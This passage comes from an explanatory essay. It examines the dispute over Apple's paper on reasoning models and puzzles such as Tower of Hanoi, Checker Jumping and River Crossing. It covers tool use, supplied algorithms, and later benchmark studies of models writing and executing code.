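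A sample of Claude's reasoning in the revised paper suggests that the word can have an effect. Claude correctly solves a two-disk Tower of Hanoi in three moves, then checks its answer repeatedly. At one point it writes that it is "second-guessing" itself because the problem required the minimum sequence. The Tower of Hanoi prompt that Apple printed contains no such requirement, so either Claude misstated its instructions or the prompt in that run differed from the published one. Apple presents the sample as an example of a model repeating itself, but at least one of the repetitions was an attempt to meet the requirement Claude had described.

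Nobody appears to have compared Blocks World scores with and without the word, so the size of its effect is unknown. The word could have lowered the models' scores on larger puzzles. It can't account for the River Crossing failures, because there the models were asked only how the group should cross.

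## Does writing a program that prints the moves count as solving the puzzle?

Writing a correct program does solve the puzzle, since anyone who runs it gets every move. But for Tower of Hanoi, it is weak evidence of reasoning, because the program is a standard exercise that models have almost certainly seen many times. It also doesn't show whether a model can carry out the steps itself, which is what Apple was testing. Less familiar puzzles make a better test, and the results on those are mixed.

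### The Lua test

Lawsen asked four models to write a function in Lua, a small programming language, that prints the solution for 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens, five times Apple's limit. The models' answers took fewer than 5,000. Lawsen reported "very high accuracy" but gave no percentage and no number of trials. Only one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was a model Apple had used, although Lawsen described them all that way. The others were Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

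A program that does the job is very short:

```
function hanoi(n, from, to, spare)
  if n == 0 then return end
  hanoi(n - 1, from, spare, to)
  print(n, from, to)
  hanoi(n - 1, spare, to, from)
end
hanoi(15, 0, 2, 1)
```

This is the standard recursive method, with one line for each of its three steps. The number 15 appears only once. If it is changed to 3, the program prints the seven moves in Apple's example, and if it is changed to 20, the program prints more than a million. A program for 15 disks is therefore no harder to write than one for three. Apple's finding was about how accuracy changes as a puzzle grows, which this test can't measure.

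A model can produce the Tower of Hanoi program by recalling it or by working it out, and the output looks the same either way. The model is probably recalling it. Marcus points out in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that any introductory computer science student should be able to write the program and that the web is full of copies. Carrying out the method by hand for hundreds of moves is a different ability, and it is the one that Apple's longer Hanoi puzzles mostly test.

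Still, a program that works for any number of disks contains the general rule, which a list of 255 moves does not. If a model had devised the program for a puzzle it had never seen, that would be better evidence of understanding than a long, correct list of moves.

### Apple's case against tools

In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues replied that letting models use tools "would tell us nothing" about whether the models understand a problem, because the standard solutions are probably in their training data. They compared their test to a calculus exam, where software could integrate the function instantly, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. Marcus had made the same comparison in June.

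The point about training data is a good answer to Lawsen, who took the programs as a sign of "intact reasoning capabilities". It applies less well to the other puzzles. Apple's researchers write elsewhere in the same appendix that they chose Checker Jumping for a follow-up test because models seemed less familiar with its solution.

The exam comparison is weaker. A student integrating by hand shows understanding by choosing a technique. Solving a ten-disk tower means applying the same simple rule 1,023 times, which is more like asking a student who has found the right formula to evaluate it a thousand times and failing them for one mistake.

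Shojaee and colleagues also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. They use it to argue that a model can use tools without understanding the problem. But the person in the room carries out instructions by hand, and does so perfectly. If the example shows that correct programs don't prove understanding, it shows the same about correct move lists.

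Some evidence supports the underlying worry. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that giving models a code interpreter, a tool that runs programs, raised the accuracy of their final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points. But their written reasoning became shallower, and it grew less coherent the more often they used the tool. A right answer can therefore come with a bad argument. This is less of a concern with a Hanoi program, because a reader can check the program itself.

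Apple's researchers also ask how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could write complex code. Models with this weakness were already doing so by June 2025. Chan noted that models could often complete software tasks that take people an hour, while models of the same generation failed at Tower of Hanoi with eight or nine disks.

Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools are valuable when no code for a problem is known and the model has to work out a solution. They are therefore closer to their critics than the exam comparison suggests, since both sides could accept a test in which models write programs for unfamiliar puzzles.

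### Giving models the algorithm

The collapse point barely moved when Apple's team put the recursive method for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt as pseudocode, an outline of a program in near-English. This suggests that the models weren't failing just because they couldn't find a method. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, told Marcus that with the algorithm supplied, "all it has to do is follow the steps".

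The result is not surprising for Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced the algorithm unprompted in Chan's rerun, so the pseudocode probably gave it no new information. This suggests that the models weren't failing for lack of a method. But the prompt allowed them to use the algorithm without requiring it, so a model that ignored it and wrote a hasty list of moves would get the same score as one that followed it and made a mistake.

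Critics had suggested that the result might apply only to Tower of Hanoi, because models already know its algorithm. Apple's researchers therefore repeated the test on Checker Jumping. They again found no meaningful improvement and concluded that models have a more general problem with executing logical steps.

The Checker Jumping pseudocode, however, is a backtracking search. It tries each checker in turn, makes a legal move, continues from the new position, and goes back to try another move when it gets stuck. It has no rule for choosing the right move, so a model following it by hand still has to search for the solution.

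| Checkers of each colour | Moves in the solution | Moves the search tries | Moves it has to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 36 | 21 |
| 4 | 24 | 90 | 66 |

These counts assume that the solver tries the checkers in order from left to right, as the pseudocode does, and stops at the first solution. With four checkers of each colour, almost three quarters of the moves it tries lead to dead ends. Apple's statement that models needed only to execute the algorithm, with no "solution discovery", is therefore misleading for this puzzle.

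The search is still small. A solver could write the board after each of the 90 moves in a few thousand tokens, well within Apple's limit. A model that fails here has a real weakness, but it may be in searching systematically rather than in following a procedure.

The checker puzzle does have a recipe. Each colour has at most one legal move at any time, because the checker next to the gap on its side can slide in or, if that checker is the other colour, the one behind can jump over it. A solution is therefore just an order of colours. With four checkers of each colour, red moves once, blue twice, red three times, blue four, red four, blue four, red three, blue twice and red once, for 24 moves. A prompt containing that rule would have tested only whether a model could carry it out.

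The form of the method may matter for Tower of Hanoi too. Someone following the recursive version by hand has to remember which calls are unfinished, up to one for each disk. The rule Meyerson and colleagues used in their million-move run doesn't require remembering these calls. But they also asked for one move at a time, so their result can't be attributed to the rule alone.

### Marcus, Chan and Willison

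Marcus thinks the failure is worse because Tower of Hanoi is so familiar. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, solved it with a program in 1957, and Marcus thinks a bright, patient seven-year-old could learn it. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training examples and break down outside it. On this view, a model that can solve a small tower but not one with eight disks has learned something less general than the method for solving the puzzle.

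Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. When critics pointed out that models can solve the puzzle with code, he called this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic and the models had needed it. But he added that retrieving known code without understanding it helps little with a new problem.

Chan asked why anyone should judge a model without its tools, when chatbot apps such as ChatGPT already include a code interpreter. He wrote that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either and would write a script instead, so by the paper's logic he too lacks generalisable reasoning. He was willing to accept that models are limited in carrying out long algorithms by hand. He called that "a very different claim" from saying they can't reason in general, especially as they can explain the puzzle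 and write the program.

Marcus had already conceded that many people fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but he argued that we invented computers to do such work without errors. He thinks artificial general intelligence, or AGI, should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. A model with a code interpreter is an attempt at that combination. He and Chan therefore disagree less about what to build than about how much of the success to attribute to the model and how well it will handle unfamiliar problems.

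Marcus had better evidence than Tower of Hanoi about how models handle unfamiliar problems. In June 2025 he cited LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark designed to exclude problems that models had already seen. Models of the time scored zero on its hard problems. The benchmark tests whether a model can devise a program rather than recall one, but scores from mid-2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

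The programmer Simon Willison cared whether language models have useful applications today, not whether they are the "road to AGI", and he thought reasoning models became more interesting when combined with tools. Marcus replied that he could grant the models some usefulness and still challenge claims that AGI is imminent. Both can be right. A working Hanoi program is useful whether the model devised it or remembered it, so its usefulness doesn't show which happened.

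### Tests with a code interpreter

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on River Crossing. Without tools, it failed every non-trivial version, including five pairs with a three-seat boat, and its answers sometimes described solvable puzzles as "logically impossible". With Python, both o4-mini and the non-reasoning model GPT-4o solved versions with two to five pairs. They typically wrote a breadth-first search, which explores every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on.

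The models' results differed at 20 pairs with four seats. GPT-4o ruled out a full search as infeasible, wrote a program based on a plausible but wrong plan, and gave an invalid answer. o4-mini also started with a wrong plan, but it used the tool to check that plan as well as to save labour. It simulated the crossings, found the mistake and switched to a method that moves people in pairs.

Khan and colleagues present this as success far beyond the point where models had collapsed, but the ferry trick makes 20 pairs with four seats an easy puzzle. Searching for a solution was also feasible, since there are about 6.3 million legal positions if a program tracks everyone by name, and only 122 if it treats the pairs as interchangeable. Neither model appears to have found that shortcut. The evidence is a few shared ChatGPT conversations, with no count of trials, so the difference between the two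 models could be due to chance.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, ran a more systematic comparison. They tested DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and Qwen 3 with thinking on and off, five times at each puzzle size. In one condition the models wrote Python and an interpreter ran it. In another they wrote pseudocode, then worked through it themselves. The table shows successes out of five at size nine.

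| Puzzle | Model | No tools | Model runs its own code | Interpreter runs the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | R1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi | V3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Checker Jumping | R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping | V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocks World | R1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Blocks World | V3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Hanoi rows show that a model can know the method without being able to carry it out. All four models wrote working programs at every size up to 13 disks, but none could work through its own code at nine disks. Blocks World is more interesting because its program is less common in textbooks. Using Python, both reasoning models solved it in every run, up to 13 blocks, while V3 succeeded in one run out of five and Qwen 3 without thinking in two out of five. This suggests that reasoning training helps models devise programs, even where it doesn't help them execute long ones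 by hand.

With Python, each model scores the same on a given puzzle at all six sizes, as we would expect if each run produced one program that worked either for every size or for none. That makes the sample five trials per puzzle rather than 30, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 percent.

Two other results are hard to trust. None of the four models ever solved Checker Jumping, with or without Python, although a program following Apple's own pseudocode would solve it. This might reflect a real weakness or, equally, a fault in the prompt or the checking program. Song and colleagues also report that R1 with Python solved River Crossing four times out of five with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. They say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which would make all of those puzzles impossible. Either they used a larger boat or their checker accepted illegal crossings.

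### Solvers and less familiar puzzles

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared twelve models on puzzles where the solver must put up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. On puzzles needing more than 20 swaps, the models succeeded 17 to 42 percent of the time unaided and 76 to 94 percent with a tool. But the tool was a ready-made program that finds exact solutions. The models only had to give it the problem and copy out the answer, and their remaining errors came from formatting and transcription. The study therefore measured how much models gain from using a perfect solver, but didn't test whether they could write one.

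The unaided results are more relevant to Apple's claims. These puzzles can be solved with bubble sort, a textbook method that swaps neighbours in the wrong order until none remain, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 percent at 10 swaps to 34 percent at 30. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised the models' scores by only about one percentage point. This counts against the idea that the models failed mainly because they cut the work short, though 21 percent of the failed attempts did end prematurely. Training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 worked solutions added 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues take this as support for an architectural limit, but acknowledge that they need larger models and more data to be sure.

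*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (March 2026) comes closer to a test without a textbook answer. It uses logic puzzles like Sudoku, which generally have no short recipe like the one for Tower of Hanoi. The benchmark compares a single direct answer with an "agentic" setting, in which a model can check its progress and correct itself. The agentic setting added 30 points for a model without built-in reasoning, but only 4.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on, which went from 28.6 to 33.3 percent, or from 24 to 28 of the 84 puzzles in that comparison. Claude still failed the other 56, so most of its failures must have had a cause other than being unable to check its work.
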